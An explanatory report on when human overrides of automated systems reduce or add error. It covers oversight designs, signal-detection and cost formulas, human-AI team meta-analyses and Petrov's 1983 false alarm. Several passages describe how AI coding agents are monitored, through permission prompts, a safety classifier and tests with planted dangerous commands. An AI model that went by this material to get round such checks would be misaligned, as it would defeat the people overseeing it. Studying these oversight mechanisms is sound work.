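# Human overrides of automated systems: when a person in the loop improves reliability and when it degrades it

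## What a human decision node is and how it can succeed or fail

Many automated systems leave part of a decision to a person. The system gives a warning, a score or a proposed action, and the person can accept or override it. Collision warning in cars is a common example. Sensors track the road ahead, software estimates the chance of a crash, and a chime sounds when the estimate passes a set level. The driver then has a moment to decide whether to brake or ignore the chime.

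A *human decision node* is a point in an automated process where a person can accept, reject or change the machine's output before it takes effect, or stop it afterwards. An *override* is a human decision that departs from the automated output. A driver who ignores a warning chime overrides the car, and so does one who brakes when no chime has sounded. Cockpits, hospitals and welfare offices have similar nodes, as did the Soviet missile-warning centre where Stanislav Petrov dismissed a false alarm of nuclear attack in 1983. Lawmakers also rely on such nodes. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems.

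A human decision node is meant to catch the machine's errors. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which polices how EU institutions handle personal data, cautions in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that adding a human does not in itself ensure better outcomes. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that oversight can also introduce inaccuracies and biases of its own. This can happen because a person with the power to reject wrong outputs can also reject correct ones.

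### Approval, veto and takeover

Designers can place the person in the process in three main ways, which are easiest to tell apart by what happens if the person does nothing.

Under *approval*, the machine waits for a person to confirm each action, so a person who does nothing blocks every action, including good ones. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI applications, uses the common term "human-in-the-loop" for systems that cannot complete any task without human operation or confirmation. AI coding agents, which write software and run commands on a user's computer, have often worked this way, prompting the user before each command.

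Under *veto*, usually called "human-on-the-loop", the machine goes ahead while a person watches and may interrupt, so doing nothing now amounts to acceptance. In the most limited form, which *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) calls the user's "observer" role, the person can only read activity logs and press an emergency off switch. Review after the fact is also a form of veto if someone can still undo the action.

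Under *takeover*, the machine works alone until it fails or reaches the edge of its competence, then hands the task to the person. If the person does nothing, nobody is doing the task. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how developers build agents on top of language models, describes takeover in software, where the agent halts and asks for human input when it encounters sensitive data, faces an irreversible operation or has low confidence. Takeover assumes that the machine can recognise its limits. The EDPS notes that a system may register high uncertainty but have no mechanism for handing over, in which case the person never learns that there was a decision to make.

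Products mix these arrangements. Amazon's *Bedrock Agents*, an example in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), lets the operator simply confirm an action, or take more control by changing its parameters or supplying context before it runs. Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, changed its default for most individual and team subscribers in August 2026. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an automated classifier now checks each action in place of the user. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. The new default moves the human decision node most of the way from approval to takeover.

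Users had been choosing to rely less on manual approval. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's finding that new users switched on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40%. Over the same span, interruptions rose from about 5% to about 9% of work steps. Anthropic thinks experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong, which amounts to a veto.

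### The four outcomes

In every arrangement, the machine's output is right or wrong, and the person accepts or overrides it. The table shows the four combinations for the car.

| Outcome | A warning sounds | No warning sounds | Effect on errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right output accepted | Obstacle ahead; the driver brakes | Clear road; the driver carries on | None |
| Wrong output overridden (*correct override*) | Clear road; the driver looks and carries on | Obstacle ahead; the driver sees it unaided and brakes | The person removes an error |
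| Wrong output accepted | Clear road; the driver brakes for nothing | Obstacle ahead; the driver carries on | The machine's error stands |
| Right output overridden (*wrong override*) | Obstacle ahead; the driver dismisses the warning | Clear road; the driver brakes for nothing | The person adds an error |

Three rates summarise how a node performs. The *machine error rate*, *e*, is the share of cases in which the automated output is wrong. The *catch rate*, *h*, is the share of wrong outputs that the person overrides correctly. The *false-override rate*, *f*, is the share of right outputs that the person rejects. When there are more than two possible answers, an override can be correct as the table defines it without improving the outcome, as when a doctor replaces one wrong diagnosis with another and the patient is no better off.

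It is hard to estimate *h* or *f* from the records of a working system. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, though they reject 39% of the agent's plans. The 97% could mean that nearly all the commands were harmless and users judged them well, or that users click without reading. Telling these apart requires knowing which outputs were wrong, so the company paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

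That measures *h* directly, and the score is poor, though the testers were working in a test environment and had no code of their own to lose. It does not measure *f*, because the swapped command was always dangerous, so a tester who refused every prompt would have had a perfect score. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, makes the same point about memory tests. Someone who answers "yes" to each of 25 previously seen faces gets 100% but may remember none of them, so the test must also include unfamiliar faces.

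### False alarms and misses

A machine that detects hazards can make two kinds of error. It can give a *false alarm* when there is no hazard, or it can fail to warn of a real one, which is called a *miss*. Any detector that works from noisy evidence will make some of both, and its designer can make one rarer and the other more common by moving the threshold at which the alarm goes off.

Wixted illustrates the trade with two people taking a recognition test. The first correctly recognises 84% of the old faces and mistakes 16% of the new ones for old. The second recognises 98% of the old faces but also mistakes half of the new ones. By the average of correct answers the second person looks worse, at 74% against 84%. Yet both separate old faces from new about equally well. The measure of that separation is *sensitivity*, written d′, which in the simplest case is

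d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. It comes to about 2 for both people. The second simply demands less evidence before saying "old".

Most safety alarms resemble the second person. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes the usual "fail-safe approach": engineers set the threshold very low so that the system misses few critical events, which makes most of its alarms false. Someone who dismisses an alarm from such a system will often be right, but the system exists for the alarms that are true.

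Rejecting a false alarm is a different task from catching a hazard that the system missed. When a chime sounds, the driver can look at the road and check whether the warning is correct. When no alarm sounds, the driver must already be watching, notice the hazard unaided and act without a prompt. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* (Drnec, Marathe and colleagues, 2016) accordingly separates *compliance*, acting as an alarm or recommendation directs, from *reliance*, taking the absence of an alarm to mean that all is well.

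The mistakes differ too. A driver who wrongly dismisses an alarm misses a problem the machine had detected, while one who wrongly intervenes when no alarm has sounded creates a false alarm. Approval prompts fall between the two cases. They show when a decision is needed, but because one appears before every action, harmless or not, a prompt is no evidence that anything is wrong.

### Complacency, bias and aversion

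*Automation complacency* is poor monitoring of a usually reliable automated system, which lets its failures go unnoticed. Definitions vary, but according to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* they generally require that a person is monitoring the system but checks it less often than they should, and that performance suffers as a result. An operator who checks at a sensible rate but misses a failure by bad luck is not complacent.

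*Automation bias* means acting on an automated system's output, or on the absence of one, despite available evidence that the system is wrong. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) quotes an older description of people using the output "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* gives the example of a driver who follows satellite navigation into a river. Complacency is mostly a failure to look for evidence, whereas automation bias is mostly a failure to give it weight. The two overlap, and Drnec and colleagues trace both to a lack of attention.

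*Algorithm aversion* is rejecting an algorithm's output in favour of a less accurate human judgment, typically after seeing the algorithm err. Rejecting an algorithm that is less accurate than the person doesn't count. Automation researchers use a broader term, *disuse*, for using a machine too little or abandoning it. Drnec and colleagues associate disuse with users who had high expectations and then saw unexpected errors, and with users who are more confident in themselves than in the machine.

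Complacency and automation bias lower *h*, and algorithm aversion raises *f*. A general instruction to trust the machine less may well raise both rates.

### What an effective overseer needs

Sterz and colleagues consider reducing risk the main purpose of oversight. They propose four requirements that a person must meet to reduce it, and hold that the four together are sufficient.

A person has *causal power* if they can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects, for example with a working stop button on a factory robot. Sterz and colleagues class a broken button as a "pseudo-option", along with workplaces that disregard the person's actions by default. Managers can also limit this power. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Client advisers had formal authority to change the result, but the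 EDPS reports that local managers in some offices discouraged or prohibited them from using it.

A person has *epistemic access* when they know enough to see that a risk is coming and which action would avert it. The knowledge need not be perfect, but acquiring it takes time. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave workshop participants 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers, or under 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating.

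*Self-control* means that the person can decide on a course of action and carry it through. A reflexive slam on the stop button still counts as self-controlled on this account. Severe lack of sleep or intoxication can remove self-control, and so can a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. The job's designer is therefore as responsible for meeting this requirement as the person doing the job. In March 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver was watching a television show on a phone. US accident investigators faulted the driver's distraction and also, according to the EDPS, a system design that did too little to keep the driver supervising.

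A person has *fitting intentions* if they want to reduce the risk, with due regard for the other people affected. Malice is the obvious reason someone might not, and Sterz and colleagues imagine a racist overseer of university admissions who overrides high rankings for applicants of colour. Performance targets are probably a more common reason. Under Robodebt, the automated scheme that Australia used from 2016 to 2019 to recover supposed welfare overpayments, staff were formally responsible for reviewing debt notices, but many passed them on without proper review because management put volume ahead of accuracy. An employee who must file a report after each override may also leave an output they know is wrong in place to avoid the paperwork.

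The four requirements are a good checklist for diagnosing why a particular node failed. They are less useful for predicting how often a node will fail, because much depends on what counts as "sufficient" knowledge or power. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave this vague, since different settings demand different amounts. Even an overseer who meets all four requirements well enough for the job can still reject some correct outputs.

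Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. The most demanding result they describe is synergy, in which the person and the machine together do better than either would alone. A person can still be worth adding without synergy, as long as the pair makes fewer errors than the machine would alone. Because a person who catches wrong outputs may also override right ones, a human decision node reduces errors only if it lowers the combined number of wrong outputs accepted and right outputs overridden.

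## When an override reduces total error

Suppose a machine handles 1,000 cases and gets 100 of them wrong (*e* = 10%). A person reviews every output, catches 60% of the wrong ones (*h* = 60%) and rejects 5% of the right ones (*f* = 5%). That person corrects 60 errors and leaves 40, but also turns 45 of the 900 right outputs into errors. The total falls from 100 errors to 85, an error rate of 8.5%.

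If the same person oversees a better machine, one that gets only 10 cases in 1,000 wrong, they correct 6 errors, leave 4 and spoil about 50 of the 990 correct outputs. Total errors rise from 10 to between 53 and 54, an error rate of 5.35%. The person is as skilled as before but has far fewer errors to catch and far more correct outputs to spoil.

### The break-even condition

The errors that remain after review come from two places. The person lets through a share e(1 − h) of all cases as uncaught machine errors, and adds a share (1 − e)f by rejecting right outputs. The machine alone would have an error rate of e, so the person helps only if

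e(1 − h) + (1 − e)f < e.

Subtracting e(1 − h) from both sides leaves (1 − e)f < eh, and dividing by e and f gives

h/f > (1 − e)/e.

This assumes that every correct override produces the right answer. Where some do not, the person has to do better still.

The left side, h/f, describes the person and is 12 here. The right side describes the machine and is 9 for the one that errs 10% of the time and 99 for the one that errs 1% of the time. The person's overrides leave total error unchanged when the machine errs in one case out of 13, or about 7.7%.

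| Machine error rate | Error rate with the person added (h = 60%, f = 5%) | Highest f at which a person with h = 60% still helps |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12% | 15% |
| 10% | 8.5% | 6.7% |
| 7.7% | 7.7% | 5% |
| 1% | 5.35% | 0.61% |
| 0.1% | 5.04% | 0.06% |

The intermediate step, (1 − e)f < eh, means that correct overrides must outnumber wrong ones. An organisation can therefore test a node by examining only the cases in which someone overrode the machine, as researchers have done with judges who depart from risk scores, and checking whether more than half of those overrides were right. In the first example 60 of 105 were right, and in the second 6 of about 56. This test is much easier than estimating *h*, but it fails when an override prevents the organisation from learning whether the machine was right. For example, a bank that rejects a loan the machine would have approved never learns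 whether the borrower would have repaid.

### When the two errors have different costs

Counting errors treats them all as equally bad. Let C₁ be the cost of accepting a wrong output and C₂ the cost of overriding a right one. The person now lowers the expected cost if

h/f > (1 − e)/e × C₂/C₁.

The person who increased the number of errors when overseeing the machine with a 1% error rate would still reduce total harm if accepting a wrong output did more than 8.25 times as much harm as overriding a correct one.

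The permission prompts in Claude Code show how much the costs matter. Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and ordinary users reject about 3% of all prompts. If nearly all of those rejected prompts were harmless, *f* is also about 3%, and h/f is about 4.5. Counting errors alone, such a reviewer would help only if more than 18% of commands were dangerous, which would be an alarming coding agent. But a needless refusal costs a few seconds, while a dangerous command can destroy a project. If the second is 1,000 times as costly as the first, even this inattentive reviewer is worth having when about one command in 4,500 is dangerous. (The two rates come from different groups of people, so this is an illustration and not an estimate.)

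Preventing a catastrophic action can justify thousands of wrong overrides. If a machine proposes ten million actions, 100 of them disastrous, the usual person, with *h* at 60% and *f* at 5%, stops 60 disasters and blocks about 500,000 harmless actions. That is more than 8,000 wrong overrides for each right one. If a disaster does 10,000 times as much harm as a needless block, the person still reduces total harm, because 60 disasters would do as much harm as 600,000 needless blocks.

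Irreversibility often makes a wrong approval this much worse than a wrong override. Someone can usually check a blocked action and approve it later, so a wrong override only causes a delay, but nobody can undo a missile strike. But if e × C₁ exceeds (1 − e) × C₂, blocking every action does less harm on average than accepting every action, and the machine should not propose such actions unless a reviewer can tell the good ones from the bad.

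A difference in harm between the two kinds of error can also be a reason to override less often, when the machine's output is itself a precaution. For example, dismissing a real fire alarm is a much worse error than evacuating for a false one, which wastes perhaps ten minutes.

### Rare events

Alarms for rare events need separate treatment, because the machine's overall error rate says little about how far to believe any one alarm. *Bayes' rule* gives the probability that an alarm is true. If *p* is the probability of a real event before the alarm sounds, then

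P(real event, given an alarm) = (p × hit rate) / [p × hit rate + (1 − p) × false-alarm rate].

Suppose a detector sounds for 99% of real events and 1% of harmless cases, and one case in 10,000 is a real event. A million cases would include 100 real events, and the detector would sound for 99 of them. It would also sound for 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless cases, so just under 1% of its alarms would be true. An alarm would still raise the probability of a real event about a hundredfold, but from only 0.01%. The same reasoning applies to the warning Petrov received in 1983, because a nuclear attack was very unlikely on any particular night.

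This detector is wrong in 1% of all cases, but it is wrong in 99% of the cases where it raises an alarm and in only about one in a million where it doesn't. So *e* is very different for a person deciding whether to override an alarm than for a person deciding whether to act without one. Dismissing alarms reduces the number of errors if the person's h/f is above about 0.01, so even dismissing every alarm would reduce errors. To reduce errors by raising alarms of their own, the person would need an h/f of almost a million.

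Dismissing every alarm would also make the detector pointless, so costs have to come back in. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, set out the standard rule for how strong the evidence must be before someone acts on it. If correct responses cost nothing, the rule is

β* = (1 − p)/p × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss).

β* is a *likelihood ratio*, meaning how many times more probable the evidence must be if the event is real than if it is not. The detector's alarm has a likelihood ratio of 99, because it sounds for 99% of real events and in 1% of cases without one. If a miss is 1,000 times as harmful as a false alarm, β* is about 10, and the person should act on the alarm even though it is 99% likely to be false. If a miss is only 50 times as harmful, β* is about 200, so the alarm alone is too weak. The person then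 also needs evidence of their own that makes a real event at least twice as likely.

The override condition is another form of the same rule, with the person's objection as the evidence that the output is wrong and h/f as the likelihood ratio of that evidence.

### How much two detectors can gain from each other

A person who has their own evidence should combine it with the machine's by using two thresholds, a lower one when the alarm sounds and a higher one when it is silent. Meyer and Kuchar work through a case in which the person and the machine each have a sensitivity (d′) of 1 and a false alarm is half as bad as a miss. Without the machine, the person's best threshold is 0.69 standard deviations below the midpoint between noise and signal. With the machine, it is 1.32 below the midpoint when the alarm sounds and 0.31 above it when the alarm is silent.

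The best alarm threshold also depends on the person monitoring it. In *Systems with Human Monitors*, Sorkin and Woods (1985) modelled the person and the alarm as two noisy channels monitoring the same process. They found that the setting designers usually choose, which gives the machine alone the best balance of hits and false alarms, is not the best one for the pair. They also found that designers could gain a lot by adjusting the setting to the operator's workload.

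Meyer and Kuchar then asked how good the pair could be with both thresholds set as well as possible. If each party could pass on its full reading of the evidence, the combined sensitivity would be √(d′ₕ² + d′ₐ²), where d′ₕ is the person's sensitivity and d′ₐ the machine's. An alarm passes on only a yes or a no, which loses information. They computed the best achievable result for many combinations and found that a simple formula fits them closely:

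d′ of the pair ≈ √(d′ₕ² + d′ₐ² − 0.3 d′ₕd′ₐ).

| Person's d′ | Machine's d′ | Better of the two alone | Best possible pair, as computed | Pair by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | about 1.3 | 1.30 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | about 1.08 | 1.05 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | about 2.06 | 2.10 |

When signals and noise are equally common and both kinds of error are equally serious, a detector with a d′ of 1 is right 69% of the time and one with a d′ of 1.3 is right 74% of the time, so two equal partners can gain about five percentage points. A machine with a d′ of 2 is right 84% of the time, and adding a person with a d′ of 1 improves that by less than one percentage point.

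These are the best possible results, and they require the person to give the machine exactly the right weight. Meyer and Kuchar measure trust by how much the person's threshold differs between when the alarm sounds and when it is silent, compared with how much it should differ. Someone who hardly changes their threshold performs about as well as they would alone, while someone who changes it far too much performs about as well as the machine would alone. Too much trust in a machine half as sensitive as the person can make the pair perform worse than the person alone, and too little trust in a machine three times as sensitive makes the pair perform worse than the machine alone. When the two are about equally good, misplaced trust loses the possible gain but does little further harm.

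People tend to move their thresholds in the right direction but not far enough, as participants did in the experiments that Meyer and Kuchar review. Some participants ran a simulated production line with a red or green warning light. They gave the light too little weight when it was informative and kept responding to it when it was unrelated to the state of the line.

By the same theory, the person at the start of this section did damage by overriding too readily. Catching 60% of wrong outputs while rejecting 5% of right ones corresponds to a respectable d′ of about 1.9 for spotting the machine's errors. But because the machine errs only 1% of the time, that person should demand much stronger evidence before overriding it. At the best threshold, they would catch about 7% of its errors and reject about 4 in 10,000 of its right outputs, which would lower the error rate only slightly, from 1%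 to 0.97%.

### Shared data and shared faults

Meyer and Kuchar's figures are based on the assumption that, for any given true state of affairs, the person's errors are unrelated to the machine's. They point out that in practice the person and the machine often receive correlated information, which reduces the benefit.

Two readings are better than one only to the extent that their errors cancel. Suppose the person and the machine each have a d′ of 1 and someone averages their full readings. If their errors are independent, the average has a d′ of 1.41. If the errors have a correlation of *r*, the average has a d′ of √(2/(1 + r)), which is 1.15 when *r* is 0.5. When *r* is 1, the second reading repeats the first and the d′ remains 1.

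A shared fault also reduces the catch rate directly. In the earlier example, the machine errs 10% of the time. If half of those errors come from a broken sensor whose readings the person also relies on, the person catches none of them but still catches 60% of the rest, so *h* falls to 30%. Adding the person now raises the error rate from 10% to 11.5%, where before it lowered it to 8.5%, even though the person is as skilled and attentive as before.

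The person needs *independent evidence*, meaning evidence whose errors do not come from the same fault as the machine's. A driver looking through the windscreen has it, while a remote operator watching the car's own camera feed has much less. *Private information*, meaning facts about the case that the machine never received, can serve the same purpose. For example, a doctor may know that a patient has stopped taking a drug that the record still lists.

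In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) used information theory to estimate how much a person contributes to the outcomes of a largely automated system, with autonomous weapons as their example. The contribution was often small even when the person held a major function. They describe operators who must decide entirely on the basis of automated inputs that they cannot evaluate. These operators can approve or refuse, but they have no basis for refusing. Experts can have a milder form of the same problem. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that human and machine judgments of research may be correlated because both draw on the same literature, datasets or conventional assumptions.

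### Evidence from experiments

According to the theory, a person should add little to a much better machine and may well make it worse. Real gains should appear mainly where the person is at least about as good as the machine. Experiments can check both predictions.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the largest test on earlier AI systems. It pools 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports each difference as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two average scores in standard deviations. A positive *g* means the combination did better.

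| Combination compared with | Experiments | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The better of human or AI alone | All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of human or AI alone | Human better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better of human or AI alone | AI better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Humans alone | All | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |

People usually performed better with AI than alone, but when the AI was already better than the people, the combination usually performed worse than the AI alone. Humans made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems, so the losses come largely from the kind of human decisions this report covers.

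In one set of experiments, people identifying fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI's advice, while the AI alone was right 73% of the time. By Meyer and Kuchar's formula, a person with 55% accuracy could add practically nothing to a machine with 73% accuracy, even if their judgments were weighted perfectly. When the task was classifying images of birds, people scored 81% alone, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine. This is plausible, but the pooled results cannot separate this effect from other differences between the tasks.

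Imperfect cooperation alone need not cause losses this large, because people working with an AI better than themselves could match it by accepting all its outputs. They evidently rejected too many of its correct answers, which fits the earlier finding that people give informative aids too little weight.

The average is a poor guide to any particular system. Almost 98% of the variation between results reflected real differences between experiments rather than chance. Tasks that required choosing among fixed options showed a loss (g = −0.27), while tasks that involved creating something, such as text or an image, showed a gain (g = +0.19) that was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Most overrides are choices among fixed options. Many experiments also measured only overall accuracy. In their preprint, Vaccaro and colleagues note that a few errors can be extremely harmful in settings such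 as radiology and bail, and that a person who prevents them may be worth keeping even if the AI is more accurate on average. The pooled results do not test this cost-weighted condition.

Participants also had little chance to learn when the AI was reliable. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. A typical experiment gave people one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on whether their answers were right. Only 10 papers included conditions with such feedback. Those conditions averaged g = +0.12 against the better partner, compared with −0.17 without feedback, though neither figure was clearly different from zero. Where the AI also explained its outputs, the averages were +0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. No experiment had varied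 feedback while holding the rest constant, so other differences between the studies could explain the pattern. Even so, the pooled losses may overstate what to expect from staff who use a system for years and find out how its cases end, although staff who never find out are closer to the participants in the experiments.

The age of the systems is another limitation. Most of the AI in the 2024 meta-analysis was older and non-generative, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the studies from 2022 and 2023, taken alone, showed no overall effect. A later review by the meta-analysis team suggests that this was not the start of an improvement. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and pool experiments with generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier set. Across 1,955 results, people with AI again did better than people alone (g = +0.53).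 In the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, the combination again did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.35, with a confidence interval from −0.52 to −0.18). Leaving out eight outlying experiments reduced the loss to −0.20.

The later review also has weaknesses. Its 171 results come from only 54 experiments, and people checked the agents' work on 30 papers at each stage. It includes only peer-reviewed studies, so the models in them are older than those now in use. If newer models are more accurate, *e* falls and the condition for a useful override becomes harder to meet, unless people also improve or the remaining errors are easier to spot. An exploratory finding was that pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. This fits the theory, since the person then no longer second-guesses the machine where the machine is stronger.

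Medical studies that compare clinicians using AI with clinicians working alone can mislead about overrides, because they do not show whether the clinicians improved on the AI. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* pooled 23 studies and found that clinicians detected 66% of cancers alone and 79% with AI, while the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared rose from 82% to 87%. Because both figures rose, the AI improved their ability to tell the two groups apart (from a d′ of about 1.3 to 1.9) and did not just make them readier to call something cancer, although the review did not find the overall gain in accuracy statistically significant. These figures support giving clinicians AI, but as *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out, people can beat their unaided performance simply by following a more accurate AI every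 time.

Many studies don't compare clinicians using AI with the AI alone. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* counted 67 diagnostic studies that compared clinicians with and without AI, and only 36 of them also reported how the AI did alone. There is even less evidence for language models. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found ten eligible studies, only two of which could be pooled for diagnostic accuracy. The pooled estimate was compatible with anything from a large loss to a very large gain. In studies that did include the AI alone, clinicians with AI did not always outperform it.

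An organisation can compare the person, the machine and the two together by randomly assigning its own cases to each. Vaccaro recommends such experiments in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, because organisations tend to overestimate how well their existing arrangements work.

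## Petrov and the Soviet false alarm of 1983

No country has ever launched a nuclear missile attack, so the evidence on how people judge warnings of one comes from a handful of false alarms. In the best known, on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a command centre near Moscow when a computer reported that the United States had launched missiles at the Soviet Union. Petrov correctly told his superiors that the alarm was false.

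Pavel Podvig, a researcher on Russian nuclear forces, surveyed incidents like this one in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025) and found almost no documentary evidence about them. Most of what historians know comes from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. Petrov explained his reasoning in interviews from 1998 onwards, at least 15 years after the event, and these accounts differ in places.

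### The night of 26 September

The Soviet Union had ringed its territory with radars that could detect warheads as they rose above the horizon. According to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000), the radars gave Soviet leaders at most about 15 minutes to decide what to do. To extend this to perhaps 30 minutes, the military added satellites that watched for the launches themselves. It formally accepted the new system, Oko ("eye"), in December 1982, nine months before the alarm. Podvig counts seven working satellites at the time, while the earlier article gives nine.

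Each satellite detected missiles by the infrared light of their exhaust. Clouds also reflect infrared light from the sun, so the designers pointed the satellites towards the edge of the Earth instead of straight down. From that angle, a rising missile soon stands out against black space, and sunlight reflected from below crosses a long stretch of air that absorbs much of it.

The satellite monitoring that night, Cosmos 1382, was near the top of its orbit, almost 32,000 km above northern Europe. Forden and colleagues calculated that a line from the satellite through Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, the main American missile field, would have reached the sun. Their best guess is that there were scattered high clouds over the base. High clouds lie above most of the air that absorbs sunlight, and near the autumn equinox the angles let them act as mirrors and reflect far more sunlight into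 the sensor than clouds normally scatter.

The siren sounded shortly after midnight and a red screen lit up with the word "launch". In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), Petrov recalled that the computer rated the alert's reliability as "highest". A minute later it reported a second launch, then a third, fourth and fifth, and the message changed from a launch to a missile strike. A 2004 Sun Journal interview describes 80 technicians and 40 officers jumping up and looking towards Petrov's desk, and Petrov shouting into an intercom for them to sit down.

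The crew checked the equipment and software and found no malfunction. They also checked the pictures from the satellite's sensors, which did not confirm a launch. Petrov telephoned his superiors and reported a false alarm. He then waited 15 minutes by one of his accounts, and 23 by another, to find out whether he was right. In the Los Angeles Times' *Russian who 'saved the world' recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015), he described himself as "only 50/50" about the decision.

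A high-level commission investigated and reportedly found that the software had mishandled the satellite's signal in difficult lighting. Petrov received a reprimand for not filling in his logbook during the emergency. The following year the Soviet Union apparently began keeping another satellite over the Atlantic, in a different type of orbit, so that reflected sunlight could not affect both views of the missile fields at once.

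### What Petrov had to go on

Petrov didn't know about the clouds or the software fault when he picked up the telephone. He doubted the alarm mainly because his training had taught him to expect an American attack to involve hundreds of missiles, and the screen showed five. He also thought a surprise attack unlikely, even in that tense autumn, three weeks after Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people aboard. And he knew that Oko was new and that false alarms happened. Forden and colleagues describe a system that the military had rushed into service with flaws, which Petrov thought the investigators preferred to blame on human error.

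Other reasons he gave are weaker. He told the BBC that he grew suspicious because the alert was so strong and had cleared all 28 or 29 levels of checking. But a real launch ought to clear them too, so this is evidence of an error only if he had grounds to think that real launches usually triggered less clear-cut alerts. In another interview, reproduced on the tribute site Bright Star Sound, he said that an attack would not start from a single base, which is a version of the argument about numbers.

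The lack of ground radar detections is the hardest piece of evidence to assess. The Los Angeles Times reports that it influenced Petrov's decision, because he trusted the radars more than the satellites. But if satellites could give 30 minutes' warning and radars only 15, the radars would also have detected nothing for about the first 15 minutes of a real attack. Petrov spoke of having a couple of minutes to analyse the situation, which was too early for the radars to help him distinguish a false alarm from an attack. The lack of detections became informative only during the wait that followed.

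The satellite pictures were better evidence, though not fully independent of the alarm. They came from the same sensors, so a reflection bright enough to resemble an exhaust plume might also have misled a person. But the people looking at the pictures did not share the faults of the algorithm that had classified the signal as a launch, and the commission found the error in that algorithm.

Accounts also differ on what Petrov did. The BBC says he decided not to report the launches to his superiors, then describes him calling army headquarters to report a malfunction. Forden and colleagues write that he "took no action". Both accounts probably mean that he refused to confirm an attack and told his superiors that the system had failed.

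A more important disagreement is about whether the alarm reached higher command before Petrov assessed it. According to Podvig, it apparently went up the whole chain of command automatically, as far as the General Staff, and Petrov's assessment followed. Forden and colleagues consider this possible, because Petrov's later account suggests that the General Staff was calling him for information. *Soviet / Russian False Alarms*, a largely unsourced list, states that no false warning went out to the higher command posts. If Podvig is right, Petrov could not stop the alarm and could only advise people who had already received it not to believe it.

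### How likely was an attack?

An example with invented numbers helps show how much depended on Petrov's belief that a real attack would be massive. Suppose that on any given night there is a 1 in 10,000 chance of an American attack and a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm that shows a few missiles. At these rates, an attack would come about once every 27 years and such a false alarm about once every three. Once a few missiles appear on the screen, Bayes' rule gives the odds of a real attack as the chance of an attack that would show only a few missiles, divided by the chance of such a false alarm.

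If 90% of attacks would produce such a display, the odds of an attack are 0.00009 to 0.001, or 9 to 100, which is a probability of about 8%. If only 1% would, the odds are 1 to 1,000, and the probability is about 0.1%. The belief that a real attack would be massive therefore makes the estimated probability of an attack about 80 times smaller.

If that belief had been wrong, Petrov would have mistaken a 1 in 12 chance of nuclear attack for a 1 in 1,000 chance. A false alarm would still have been more likely, by 11 to 1, but few people would call a 1 in 12 chance negligible. Even a modest doubt about his training should have mattered. Suppose he had given it a 90% chance of being right, so that 1% of attacks start small, and a 10% chance of being badly wrong, so that 90% do. The odds of an attack would then be roughly 1 to 100, ten times higher than if he had been sure of his training. Almost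 all of that risk would come from the possibility that the training was wrong.

The other assumptions matter as well.

| Chance of attack that night | Share of attacks that would look like this | Chance of such a false alarm | Odds of attack | Probability of attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 1 in 1,000 | 9 to 100 | 8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 to 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 1 in 100 | 9 to 1,000 | 0.9% |
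| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 1 in 1,000 | 9 to 10 | 47% |
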